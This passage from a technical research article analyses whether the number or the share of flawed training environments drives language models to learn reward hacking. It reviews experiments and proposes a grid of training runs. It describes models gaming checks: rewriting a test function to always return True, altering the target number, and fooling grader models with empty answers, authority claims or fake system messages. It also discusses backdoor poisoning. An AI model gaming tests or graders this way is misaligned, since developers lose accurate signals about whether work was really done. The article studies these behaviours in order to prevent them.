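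No comparable threshold exists for hacks under GRPO, according to Gupta and Joshi. For simpler training that follows the exact gradient of the average reward, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition for hacks to become a larger share of rewarded attempts. Let q be their current share. Let g_C, g_H and g_N be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct answers, hacks and rejected attempts more likely. The share grows exactly when

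(g_H − g_C) · (g_C − g_N) + q‖g_H − g_C‖² > 0

The term with q is never negative and grows as hacks make up more of the rewarded attempts, so hacking can reinforce itself. The other term measures a side effect of the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones. It is positive when that change also favours hacks over correct answers, and negative when it favours correct answers over hacks.

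If training can only change how often the model hacks, and honest attempts keep succeeding at the rate s, the condition for hacking to grow reduces to f > s. In a real network, the side effect can outweigh the payoff, so hacking may grow below the threshold or shrink above it. Adding sound environments helps only if the model can solve some of the new tasks, because the added correct answers are what lower q.

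Rajan gives a rough idea of q in practice. A language model reviewed 873 training runs behind an open coding agent and judged that 6.9% of them produced wrong fixes that passed the tests. Many of these may be honest mistakes, but training still rewards them.

### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct experimental claim that the fraction decides whether a model learns to hack. Its environment is based on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two Python files, `solution.py`, which contains the numbers, the target and an empty line for the answer, and `test.py`, which contains the function that checks the answer. The model returns edited versions of both files, and the proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward checks the answer against the original numbers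 and target, so the team can measure hacking exactly.

In tasks such as reaching a target of 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, models found two hacks. They rewrote the checking function to return True for any answer, or they changed the target to a number they could reach, such as 175.

The team collected about 16,000 worked examples, or traces, from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This common filter can't remove hacks, because hacks pass the test too. About 1.2% of the remaining traces (about 187) were hacks, which o4-mini produced without being told to cheat. The team fine-tuned models on these traces and then trained them with GRPO on 4,000 new problems, using only the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting.

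Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. With it, some of the other six did too. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hack rates of 80–90% during training, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Removing the hacking traces before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B kept its hack rate near zero throughout training, so that model learned to hack only when the 1.2% was included.

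Khalifa and colleagues then asked whether the more resistant models had seen too few hacks. They kept each fine-tuning set at 2,000 traces and replaced honest traces with hacks until hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the set. The table shows roughly where each model's hack rate settled in the reinforcement learning that followed.

| Model | 5% (100 hacks) | 10% and 20% (200 and 400 hacks) |
|---|---|---|
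| Llama-3.2-3B | 80%, reached more slowly | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

In all three models, hacking took off latest with the 5% set. The team concludes that the share of hacks caused the difference, since the dataset size was constant. They contrast this with the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because with the total fixed at 2,000, doubling the share also doubles the number of hacking traces, from 100 to 200 to 400. If only the number mattered, the results could look the same. The ablation rules out dataset size as the reason for the differences, but it can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number.

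The Qwen2.5-3B result is also hard to interpret because this model was one of the two that learned to hack with no fine-tuning. Its hack rate in that run was about 60%, compared with 19% when it was fine-tuned on 100 hacking traces and 1,900 honest ones. The honest traces may have steered it away from a hack it would otherwise have found. Without a run on 2,000 honest traces, we can't tell how much the 100 hacking traces contributed.

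The team's models needed a higher concentration of hacks than those in the poisoning study, and the lack of a trigger explains this better than model size does. Without a trigger, the hacking traces competed directly with the honest solutions. The team suggests that the cause was its models' much smaller size, but the models in this ablation have about 3 billion parameters, well within the range of sizes in the poisoning study.

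Comparing the two experiments gives better evidence that the share of hacking traces matters than the ablation does alone. In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B saw about 187 hacking traces, a share of 1.2%, and its hack rate stayed below 20%. In the ablation it saw only 100, a share of 5%, and its hack rate reached about 80%. The model hacked far more after seeing about half as many hacking traces, which is hard to explain if only their number matters.

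But the two experiments also differed in several other ways. The appendix gives the same fine-tuning settings for both, including batches of 16 traces, so one pass through the data took about 975 updates in the main experiment and 125 in the ablation. The paper states the number of passes, five, only for the main experiment. If the ablation also used five, Llama-3.2-3B had nearly eight times as much fine-tuning in the main experiment, almost all of it on honest solutions. It probably started reinforcement learning better at the game, with less to gain from a hack. The comparison therefore supports the idea that honest data can offset a given number of hacks, but it doesn't show whether the smaller share of hacks or the extra training was responsible.

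Above all, the share in these experiments is of fine-tuning traces, not hackable environments. Every problem in the reinforcement learning stage was hackable, so f was 100% in every run. By the payoff argument, every model should have learned to hack, but six of the eight models without fine-tuning got better at the game instead, probably because they rarely tried a hack.

The traces probably mattered because they changed how often the models tried a hack. If a fine-tuned model hacks at about the rate found in its training data, a group of eight attempts contains at least one hack 9% of the time when 1.2% of the traces are hacks, 34% at 5% and 83% at 20%. That would explain why a higher share of hacking traces made hacking start sooner and why Llama-3.2-3B ended up at the same level in every arm. These results don't show what would happen if most of the reinforcement learning environments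 were sound.

Another test in the same paper comes closer to that question because it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's reward for a hack during reinforcement learning, from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three reductions kept the hack rate below 20%, and larger ones worked better, while the model kept improving at the game. The payoff argument predicts this result for a model that can become good at the honest task. Qwen2.5-7B can, since it solved about 78% of the problems after fine-tuning on clean traces. But lowering the reward this way requires a detector that recognizes successful hacks, and a developer who had one could use it to find and repair the flawed environments.

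## The case that rewarded attempts decide

In Countdown-Code, most models didn't learn to hack even at f = 100%, probably because they almost never tried. A model learns a hack only when it tries the hack and gets rewarded. On this view, H and f matter only through their effect on rewarded exposure, the expected number of rewarded hacks per training step.

### Planting hacks at different rates

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether rewarded exposure, measured before training, predicts which hack a model will learn. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A second language model, the judge, compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. Some such judges accept worthless answers as correct, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" with nothing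 after them. The team studied 14 kinds of worthless answer and seven judges.

For each kind, the rewarded exposure is

x = B × p × a

where B is the number of attempts per step (256 here), p is the propensity, or how often the model produces that kind of answer before training, and a is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. A model that claims special authority for its answer in 2.13% of attempts, with a judge that accepts the claim 61% of the time, has an exposure of about 3.3 rewarded hacks per step.

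The untrained model almost never produced these answers (19 times in 174,760 attempts), so the team planted them by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. They divided the 14 kinds into three groups and planted each kind at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, depending on its group. They made three starting models this way, rotating the rates in a Latin square so that every group had each rate once. Each judge's acceptance rates stayed the same while the models' propensities changed, which separates the two factors.

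The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Four judges each graded hard and easy problems in separate runs for all three starting models (24 runs), three more judges graded only hard problems (9 runs), and three control runs had nothing planted. Onset meant that a hack's share of test outputs had risen by at least five percentage points at two successive checks.

### Which hack came first, and when

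Hacking took off in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first hack to take off was the one with the highest exposure, the product of propensity and the judge's acceptance rate. That hack had the highest acceptance rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it had neither.

The planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a developer would expect to find by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs in which they planted only two kinds of answer, totaling 3% to 3.8% of the data, and recorded their predictions beforehand. Exposure correctly predicted the winning hack in all six. In four other runs, they blocked one hack by rule, as a developer might patch a known flaw, and exposure correctly predicted the next winner in three.

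Higher exposure also brought earlier onset. The line fitted to the 12 first onsets is

ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln x

where t is the onset step, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. By onset, each hack had collected between 234 and 804 rewards. The team suggests that onset needs a roughly fixed number of rewards, although the largest number here is more than three times the smallest.

A simple growth model shows why that number might vary so little. In the equation that Rad and colleagues derived for GRPO, the probability of a rare behaviour changes at a rate proportional to its square, because a model that seldom tries something seldom gets to learn from it. If a hack grows this way, with dp/dt = k × a × p² for some constant k, it goes from p₀ to p₁ in

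t = (1/p₀ − 1/p₁) / (k × a)

steps. When p₀ is small, this is close to one over the exposure, up to a constant. Along the way the hack collects (B/k) × ln(p₁/p₀) rewards. A hack that starts at 0.1% instead of 1% takes about ten times as long to reach 50%, but it collects only about 1.6 times as many rewards.

The evidence that a higher propensity causes hacking is weaker than the evidence that exposure predicts it. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, none of the 112 cases planted at 0.3% reached onset, compared with 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4.0%. The planned test of this trend gave p = 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The test had little power because only four kinds of answer ever reached onset in these runs, and even the strongest possible trend with those four would have given p = 0.017. The controls point the same way, since all three matching runs with planted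 hacks reached onset and none of the three controls did.

### Why hacking appeared only on hard problems

All hacking in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight tries. On the easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, the rate of hacking stayed flat even for hacks with an exposure of up to 9.4. Of the 12 pairs of runs with the same judge and starting model, seven had hacking only on the hard problems, and none had it only on the easy problems.

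Part of the explanation is the size of the advantage. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight attempts in a group, each accepted attempt has an advantage of

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The factor 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of attempts at hard problems and 61–67% of attempts at easy ones. An accepted hack therefore got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

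That difference can't be the whole explanation. On hard problems, an exposure of 1.92 was enough for onset. Rewards on easy problems are worth about 2.6 times less, so an exposure of 9.4 there should count like 3.6 on hard problems, which is well above 1.92. The missing part is the cost of rejected hacks. When the judge accepts a hack at rate a and the average attempt at rate q, the hack's average advantage is roughly

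(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

which is positive only if the hack does better than the average attempt. One judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems. If it accepts 21% of all attempts, the average advantage of "{" is about +1.0, but if it accepts 64%, the advantage is slightly below zero. This is the payoff argument again, with the acceptance rate in the place of f. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this advantage by propensity, the resulting score separated the hacks that took off from the others even better than exposure did.

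The one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked hack fits this explanation. Exposure predicted that the model would learn to use a fake system message, which the judge accepted on 30% of problems. But the judge also accepted 26% of the starting model's answers, so the message added little reward and never became common.

The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found a different effect of difficulty, in which models that had finished training tried to hack more often as games got harder. During training, difficulty could both make a model try more hacks and make each successful hack count for more.

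Easy tasks don't protect against every hack. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which Llama 3.2 1B wrote short texts that had to follow rules, such as using no commas. The reward also included a secret bonus for the word "silver":

reward = (1 − w) × (score on the rules) + w × (1 if the text contains "silver", otherwise 0)

where w is the weight of the bonus. Half of the texts contained "silver" after 38 steps when a text had to pass every rule to score at all, which the model almost never managed. When only the easiest rule counted and the model had full marks from the start, it took 47 steps. Hacking was slowest, at 77 steps, when the score was an average over seven rules and the model could improve gradually. The company gives one figure per setting, so the smaller differences may be chance.

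The two sets of results differ because the hacks earn their reward in different ways. A lone "{" replaces an honest answer, so it gains nothing when the honest answer would have passed. The word "silver" adds to whatever the text has already earned, and once every text has full marks, only "silver" makes one text score higher than another. Prime Intellect also tried banning the letter "v", so that using "silver" broke the rules. The ban encouraged hacking, apparently because it made a good honest score so hard to reach that the bonus was easier to get.

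### From one judge to a mixture

Lyu and colleagues used the same judge for every problem in a run, so they never diluted hackable environments with sound ones. Extending their formula to a mixture is an inference, but a natural one. If only a share f of attempts take place in hackable environments, then

rewarded exposure = B × f × p × a

Here p is the conditional hack rate (the share of attempts in hackable environments that hack), and a is the share of those hacks that earn the reward.

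Suppose each step has 256 attempts, the model hacks in 1% of its attempts at hackable environments, every hack is rewarded, and onset needs 400 rewarded hacks. If every environment is hackable, the exposure is 2.56 rewarded hacks per step and onset comes after about 156 steps. If 10% are hackable, the exposure is 0.256 and onset comes after about 1,560 steps. The observed range of 234 to 804 rewarded hacks would put onset in the diluted case between about 910 and 3,140 steps. These figures all assume that the hack rate stays at 1% until onset. The fitted line, which accounts for hacks becoming more common during training, gives about 107 steps when every environment is hackable and 1,150 when 10% are, although the second figure is far outside the range of the data.

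On this view, both earlier answers are partly right for the developer with 40 flawed environments. With eight attempts at each of 64 environments per step and a hack rate of 0.8%, 400 rewarded hacks take about 980 steps when the mixture has 400 environments and about 9,800 when it has 4,000. But one pass through the larger mixture also takes ten times as many steps, so onset comes after about 156 passes in both cases. The share f decides the outcome if the developer trains for a fixed number of steps, and the count H decides it if the developer trains for a fixed number of passes. The result of any dilution test therefore depends on how the training budget is set. This would explain why Guo and colleagues, who fixed the number of passes, saw almost no effect of dilution.

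The judges provide a limited test of the mixture formula, because a judge that accepts "{" on some share of problems makes roughly that share hackable with "{". One judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%. The model it was built from, also used as a judge, accepted them on only 13% and 37%. With the same three starting models and the same hard problems, the first judge led to hacking in all three runs and the second in one. A smaller hackable share did protect the model, but the number of problems was the same for both judges, so H fell along with f.

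### Is any exposure low enough to be safe?

No hack with an exposure below 1.92 reached onset in the main runs. If hacks below that exposure never reach onset, dilution can prevent hacking altogether, and the diluted mixture with an exposure of 0.256 is safe. If they didn't reach onset only because the runs stopped at 300 steps, the hack in that mixture will reach onset with more training.

The step limit probably explains part of the floor. According to the fitted line, a hack needs an exposure of about 0.94 to reach onset by step 300, so hacks below that level had too little time. Hacks between 0.94 and 1.92 should have reached onset between about step 144 and step 300, but none did. This is weak evidence for a real floor. Only eight of the hard-problem runs with planted hacks had no hack above 1.92, and three of those used a judge that accepted almost none of the worthless answers. In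 other runs, a stronger hack had already taken over. The fit also includes only runs that reached onset in time, so it probably makes weak hacks look faster than they are.

The later stages of the runs with two planted hacks are also evidence against a fixed floor. In three of them, a second hack with a starting exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46 spread after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The judge accepted the second hack more often, which gave it an advantage once the first had become the typical answer. Exposure at the start of training therefore predicts which hack spreads first, but not necessarily which one lasts.

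Longer runs suggest the same caution. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes runs with deliberately biased judges. Gupta and Joshi report that hacking began after 68 to 478 steps, depending on the type of bias, so a 300-step limit would have missed the slowest cases. Models never exploited two of the eight biases, so a longer run doesn't guarantee that a model finds every flaw.

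Prime Intellect concluded from its keyword experiments that no hack is rare enough to be safe. It asked the same small model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded a different secret word in each 100-step run.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
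| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Even "Tuesday", which doesn't belong in a story about an ancient forest, was in almost half of the stories by the end. But the starting rates for the rare words are very uncertain. All six percentages match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared once and "copper" twice. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The experiment shows that a model can learn a hack it had tried perhaps once in several hundred attempts, but not what happens at one in a million. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, a behaviour with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

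Rarity also delayed these hacks less than the exposure formula predicts. "Copper" was five times rarer than "midnight", so it should have taken about 90 steps, but it took 45. The learning rate was a hundred times higher than in the experiments with judges, and the use of a keyword may have grown by a steady percentage at each step. If so, the time to onset depends on the logarithm of the starting rate, and a tenfold drop in propensity delays onset much less than a tenfold drop in f, which presumably slows the growth itself. The starting rate isn't the only influence on timing, since *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that models that hacked more before training sometimes reached onset later.

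### Rewarded mistakes that never became a habit

Rewarding many wrong answers doesn't always teach a model to hack. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small coding models on 250 Python exercises for 400 steps, basing the reward on each exercise's original tests, of which there were about three. A much larger set of tests, which had no effect on the reward, identified wrong programs that had passed the original ones. In the main model's runs, these programs made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change well within chance. The share didn't grow in the other two models either, or when Zhang doubled the length of training.

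Some of these programs may have been correct. Zhang audited all 2,821 cases from the main model and could confirm only 47.6% as wrong, partly because some of the extra tests were faulty. But even the confirmed errors didn't become more common. In about 12% of the groups with at least one rewarded attempt, every rewarded program had failed the larger tests, so only programs that failed them received positive advantage, and the model still didn't produce more of them.

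The likely reason is that the mistakes had little in common. On the exercise that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed cases were different programs. A model can submit a lone "{" on every problem, so each reward makes the next use more likely, but a reward for one particular bug does little to teach it how to pass the next exercise. An experiment therefore has to count rewarded exposure separately for each repeatable hack. If a developer's 40 flawed environments accept 40 unrelated mistakes, the total number of rewarded hacks could be high while the exposure for each one stays close to zero. However, these models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might discover a strategy that works in all the flawed environments, such as writing code only for the tests it expects.

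### Sound tasks may push back

The mixture formula leaves out any effect that an attempt in a sound environment has on hacking. By the payoff argument, however, training discourages a hack when f is below the honest success rate, provided that the model can't tell the two kinds of environment apart and the hack replaces honest work. In the diluted example, f is 10%. If the honest success rate were 20%, the hack would become rarer, and the onset that the formula predicts at step 1,560 would never come. If the rate were 5%, training would still favor the hack, and dilution would only delay its onset.

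Egashira and colleagues observed this kind of pushback within a single faulty environment. They rewarded any answer containing a chosen three-token phrase and checked whether answers with that phrase were correct more or less often than average. A rare phrase became more common during training if its answers were correct more often. If they were correct less often, the phrase became less common despite the false reward, because correct answers were also rewarded.

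Training suppresses a rare hack slowly, for the same reason that it reinforces one slowly. A model that hacks in one attempt in a thousand is seldom punished for it. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, the probability of a losing behaviour shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The hack could therefore persist at a low rate and start to be rewarded later, for example when the developer moves on to harder tasks.

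A falling share of hacks among successful attempts doesn't prove pushback either, because that share can fall while hacking becomes more common, as Moya and colleagues point out. If a model goes from 1% hacks and 9% honest successes to 2% hacks and 38% honest successes, hacks fall from 10% to 5% of its successes, but its rewarded exposure doubles.

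## Separating number from fraction: the grid of runs and the training budget

Because f = H/N, changing one of the three quantities changes at least one of the others. Adding hackable environments to a training set of fixed size raises both H and f, so the fixed-size ablation in Countdown-Code couldn't separate their effects.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) has the same problem in a much simpler setting. The researchers trained a model with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. Their checker accepted one chosen wrong answer on every problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. After training, 2.5% of the rewarded answers were wrong when every problem had its own wrong answer, compared with 16.0% when all 64 shared one. The researchers attribute the rise to the share of problems that accept a given wrong answer, and they give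 a theoretical reason for it. But the total was always 64, so a wrong answer shared by 32 problems was always shared by half of them, and the results on their own can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the share.

### Three sweeps

A sweep is a series of training runs that differ in a planned way. An experimenter can hold any one of the three quantities fixed and vary the other two.

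| Held fixed | What changes | If the number decides | If the share decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | N grows, f falls | Hacking stays the same | Hacking becomes rarer |
| N | H and f grow | Hacking becomes more common | Hacking becomes more common |
| f | H and N grow | Hacking becomes more common | Hacking stays the same |

The sweep with H fixed matters most, because it corresponds to the developer's purchase of 3,600 sound environments, but its result is hard to interpret alone. If hacking becomes rarer, the cause could be the lower hackable share or the larger total, since a model that practises on more tasks may get better at honest work. If hacking stays the same, H may also make no difference in that range, for example because the model hacks at nearly every opportunity in every run. A sweep with f fixed shows what a larger total does when the share doesn't fall. A sweep with N fixed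 can't separate the effect of number from that of fraction, but it does show whether H matters in that range.

Two runs that differ in both H and N can be even more useful, because the two views may predict opposite results. The poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues include such a pair for each of the two smaller models they trained from scratch. One run used the model's smallest dataset, with 100 poisoned documents, and the other used its largest, with 250 poisoned documents and four times as much text. The poisoned share was 1.6 times as high in the first run, but only the second installed the backdoor, the reverse of what the share view predicts.

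### Nine mixtures

Crossing three values of H with three values of N gives nine training mixtures, with these shares of hackable environments:

| | N = 128 | N = 512 | N = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 8 | 6.25% | 1.56% | 0.39% |
| H = 32 | 25% | 6.25% | 1.56% |
| H = 128 | 100% | 25% | 6.25% |

Each value of H and N is four times the one before, so the same shares recur along the diagonals. Three mixtures have a share of 6.25%, two have 25% and two have 1.56%. If only the share matters, the three mixtures at 6.25% should produce equal amounts of hacking, although H varies sixteenfold between them. If only the number matters, the three mixtures in each row should match. Each prediction applies whatever the shape of the relationship, even if hacking starts abruptly at some threshold.

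The mixture with H = N = 128 contains no sound environments, so it shows how quickly the model learns the hack without dilution. It can't show any effect of sound environments, so the analysis should also be run without it.

The mixtures should differ only in H and N. One way to do this is to build 2,048 sound tasks and make a second, flawed version of 128 of them. Raising H then means switching some tasks to their flawed versions, and raising N means adding sound tasks. With the `run_tests()` loophole, the two versions of a task differ only in whether the environment defines the checker before or after the model's code.

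Zhang made a similar comparison for a whole training set. One group of runs used the weak original tests and the other used about 105 generated tests per exercise, with the same exercises, random seeds and compute. On unseen exercises, the models trained with the weak tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower. But the generated tests replaced the original ones instead of adding to them, so the switch could also change the reward for an honest solution. A better pair of versions would reward honest work identically and differ only in how they reward the hack.

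Small sets should be contained in larger ones, so that a bigger mixture adds environments without replacing any. *RLVE* (2025) did this with nested collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. The results may still depend heavily on which eight flawed tasks are in the smallest sets. Deng and colleagues estimated how strongly a rewarded hack on one coding problem encourages hacks on others, and found that this influence varied by problem. Each repeat of the grid should therefore use a new random choice of flawed tasks.

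The proportion of each kind of flaw also needs to stay the same as H changes. If the first eight environments shared one flaw and the next 24 each had a different one, raising H from 8 to 32 would add no practice at the original hack. In the multiplication experiment, all 64 problems were hackable in every run, but the outcome still changed with how many accepted the same wrong answer.

### Measuring how far dilution works

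The truth may well lie between the two views, and a regression can estimate where. Let p be the conditional hack rate on a set of hackable test environments that is the same for all nine mixtures. The model is

logit(p) = a + b ln H + c ln N

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds of hacking. Multiplying H by four always adds b ln 4 to the logit, and multiplying N by four adds c ln 4. The constant a sets the overall level.

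The number view predicts c = 0, because N makes no difference once H is fixed. The share view predicts c = −b, because b ln H − b ln N equals b ln f. A positive c would mean that sound environments make hacking more common. Both views require b to be positive. If it isn't, the experiment can't distinguish them. The regression can't include ln f as a third predictor, because ln f equals ln H − ln N.

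The following hack rates are invented to illustrate the calculation:

| Invented data | N = 128 | N = 512 | N = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 8 | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| H = 32 | 40% | 28% | 15% |
| H = 128 | 76% | 58% | 44% |

Because the grid is complete and evenly spaced in logarithms, the least-squares estimates of b and c depend only on the average logits of the outer rows and columns. The average is −2.35 for H = 8 and 0.41 for H = 128. The logarithms of these two values differ by ln 16, or 2.77, so b = (0.41 + 2.35) / 2.77 ≈ 1.00. The average is −0.30 for N = 128 and −1.64 for N = 2,048, which are also a factor of 16 apart, so c = (−1.64 + 0.30) / 2.77 ≈ −0.48.

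Neither view fits these numbers. Hacking falls along each row, which contradicts the number view, and rises from 16% to 44% across the three mixtures with a 6.25% share, which contradicts the share view.

The ratio −c/b determines how much H can grow with N before hacking becomes more common. If N grows by a factor of k, H can grow by a factor of k^(−c/b). With the invented data, a tenfold larger training set allows about three times as many flaws. The developer with 40 flaws among 400 environments could accept about 120 among 4,000, compared with 40 on the number view and 400 on the share view. The curve that Souly and colleagues fitted to their GPT-3.5 results corresponds to a ratio of only about 0.03.

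Real results will vary more, even between runs with identical settings. When all 64 multiplication problems shared a wrong answer, the final share of rewarded answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56% across ten such runs. In the experiments with flawed judges, a single hack usually either came to dominate a run or failed to spread. An average hack rate of 40% could therefore mean that the model hacks nearly always in four runs out of ten and hardly ever in the others. A smooth curve would describe such results badly.

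Time to onset is a useful second outcome for this reason. Lyu and colleagues used a survival model, which estimates the chance of onset at each step among runs that haven't reached it yet, so it also uses data from runs that ended without onset. In their data, multiplying the exposure by about 2.7 made onset roughly ten times as likely at any given step (interval 5 to 59 times). The same kind of model can use ln H and ln N as predictors, and the number and share views' predictions about b and c stay the same.

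### How the training budget can decide the answer

The experimenter still has to choose how long to train on each of the nine mixtures. As with the developer's two mixtures, that choice can make results from the same model appear to support either view.

Suppose every training step uses 16 environments with 16 attempts at each, the default in Deng and colleagues' experiments. If every run lasts 320 steps, it includes 81,920 attempts, and a share f of them are hackable episodes (attempts in hackable environments). If every run instead makes 10 passes through its training set, each hackable environment gets 160 attempts, however large N is. The number of hackable episodes is therefore proportional to H/N with fixed steps and to H with fixed passes.

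| Hackable episodes | 320 steps, N = 128 | 320 steps, N = 512 | 320 steps, N = 2,048 | 10 passes, any N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 8 | 5,120 | 1,280 | 320 | 1,280 |
| H = 32 | 20,480 | 5,120 | 1,280 | 5,120 |
| H = 128 | 81,920 | 20,480 | 5,120 | 20,480 |

Now suppose that onset depends only on rewarded exposure. The model hacks in 2% of hackable episodes, every hack earns the reward, and onset comes after 400 rewarded hacks, which takes 20,000 hackable episodes. With 320 steps, three mixtures reach onset: 32 of 128, 128 of 512 and 128 of 128. These are the mixtures with a share of at least 25%, so the experimenter would report that the share determines onset. The model learns in the same way with 10 passes, but onset then comes in every mixture with H = 128 and in no others, so the experimenter would report that the number determines onset.

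The regression doesn't prevent this mistake. If logit(p) rises by k for each unit increase in the logarithm of the number of hackable episodes, the regression gives b = k and c = −k on a grid with fixed steps, as the share view predicts, but b = k and c = 0 on a grid with fixed passes, as the number view predicts.

This problem affects the evidence for the number view as well as the runs by Guo and colleagues with their fixed number of passes. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, training went through the data once, so the number of poisoned examples in the dataset was also the number the model saw, and exposure alone would produce the same result.

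In one set of Pythia experiments from the same poisoning study, each run lasted 300 steps and poison made up 0.1% to 5% of the examples, or about 300 to 15,000 poisoned examples per run. Models learned the backdoor in fewer steps when poisoned batches were more frequent, so comparing them at a given step would favour the share view, even though they needed about the same number of poisoned examples.

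The more realistic budget depends on why a developer buys more environments. A developer with a fixed computing budget would train for about the same number of steps on any set. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), for example, gave every run 7,680 training samples while varying the set of environments. A developer who wants to train for longer without more repetition would keep the number of passes about the same. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) instead used extra compute for more passes over the same prompts, which gives a model more chances to exploit every flaw even when H, N and f stay the same.

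A third option is to stop every run after the same number of hackable episodes. If that number is 5,120, a run needs 20/f steps, so the mixture without sound environments needs 20 steps and the mixture with 8 hackable environments out of 2,048 needs 5,120. If exposure alone determines the hack rate, it should be the same in all nine mixtures, and b and c should both be zero. A negative c would suggest that sound environments counteract hacking, and a positive b would suggest that models learn hacking better from varied flaws than from repeated ones.

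This option also has a drawback, because the longest run has 256 times as much training as the shortest. Its model will probably be much better at the honest task, which could make hacking less attractive. No training budget keeps everything equal, but stopping after a fixed number of rewarded hacks would be worse, because the length of each run would then depend on how quickly the model learns to hack, which is the outcome of the experiment.

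An experimenter doesn't need separate runs for each rule. An experimenter who tests the model at regular intervals during a long enough run can plot the same measurements against steps, passes or hackable episodes.

### Repeated environments and new ones

In each of the three mixtures where 6.25% of environments are flawed, the model has completed 5,120 hackable episodes after 320 steps. In the smallest mixture, it has visited 8 flawed environments 40 times each. In the largest, it has visited 128 an average of 2.5 times each. Comparing mixtures along this diagonal of the grid at a fixed number of steps therefore tests whether the model learns more from new flaws than from repeats of old ones, although the mixtures also differ in how often sound tasks repeat.

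Uneven sampling can test this without changing N. If training picks each hackable environment w times as often as each sound one, the share of hackable episodes is

f = wH / (wH + N − H)

With H = 8, N = 512 and w = 4.2, f is 6.25%, the same as in a run with 32 flawed environments and even sampling. The two runs have the same total number of environments, the same share of episodes from flawed environments and the same exposure at the start, but one has 8 distinct flaws and the other has 32.

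Sampling can also become uneven by accident. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes a way to speed up GRPO by favouring prompts that the model passes about half the time. If a flawed task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, its pass rate starts near zero, goes through 50% as the hack spreads and ends near 100%. Such a sampler would pick the task most often while the hack is spreading, so f would change during training even though H/N doesn't. Sampling environments evenly avoids this. An experimenter who can't do that should record how many episodes each environment got.

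*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested repetition in ordinary learning by training models on smaller sets of mathematics problems, repeated more often to keep the total amount of training fixed. Performance didn't suffer noticeably with up to 25 repeats, but the models clearly overfitted at 100. The smallest mixtures in the grid get 40 passes in 320 steps, which is between those two levels.

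*RLVE*, by contrast, reports that models kept improving on unfamiliar tasks as the number of training environments grew, and that more data from a single environment wasn't enough. Each of its environments is a program that can generate endless problems of one kind, so it corresponds to a whole family of environments in the sense used here. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) similarly reports that spreading 20,000 problems over four kinds of coding task gave better results on mathematics benchmarks than taking all 20,000 from one kind.

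These results are compatible because Tan and colleagues repeated problems of one kind and found no lasting harm on similar problems, while the other two experiments varied the range of tasks and tested on different ones. If hacking follows the same pattern, frequent exposure to a few flaws may be enough to teach the model a hack, but the model may need to encounter many different flaws before it hacks in unfamiliar environments. H could then affect generalization even if exposure alone determines when hacking starts.

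Repeats may also be less useful than new environments because GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group succeeds. Once a model reliably hacks eight environments, it gets little further training from them, while a set of 128 may still contain some it hasn't mastered. Counting only the visits where attempts earned different rewards better measures how much the model could learn from the flawed tasks.

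### Batches, learning rate and order

When 6.25% of environments are hackable, a step with 16 environments contains one hackable environment on average. With random sampling, about a third of steps contain none and others contain several. Putting exactly one in every step removes this noise, but it doesn't make different shares comparable, because a step contains four hackable environments at 25%, while only every fourth step contains one at 1.56%.

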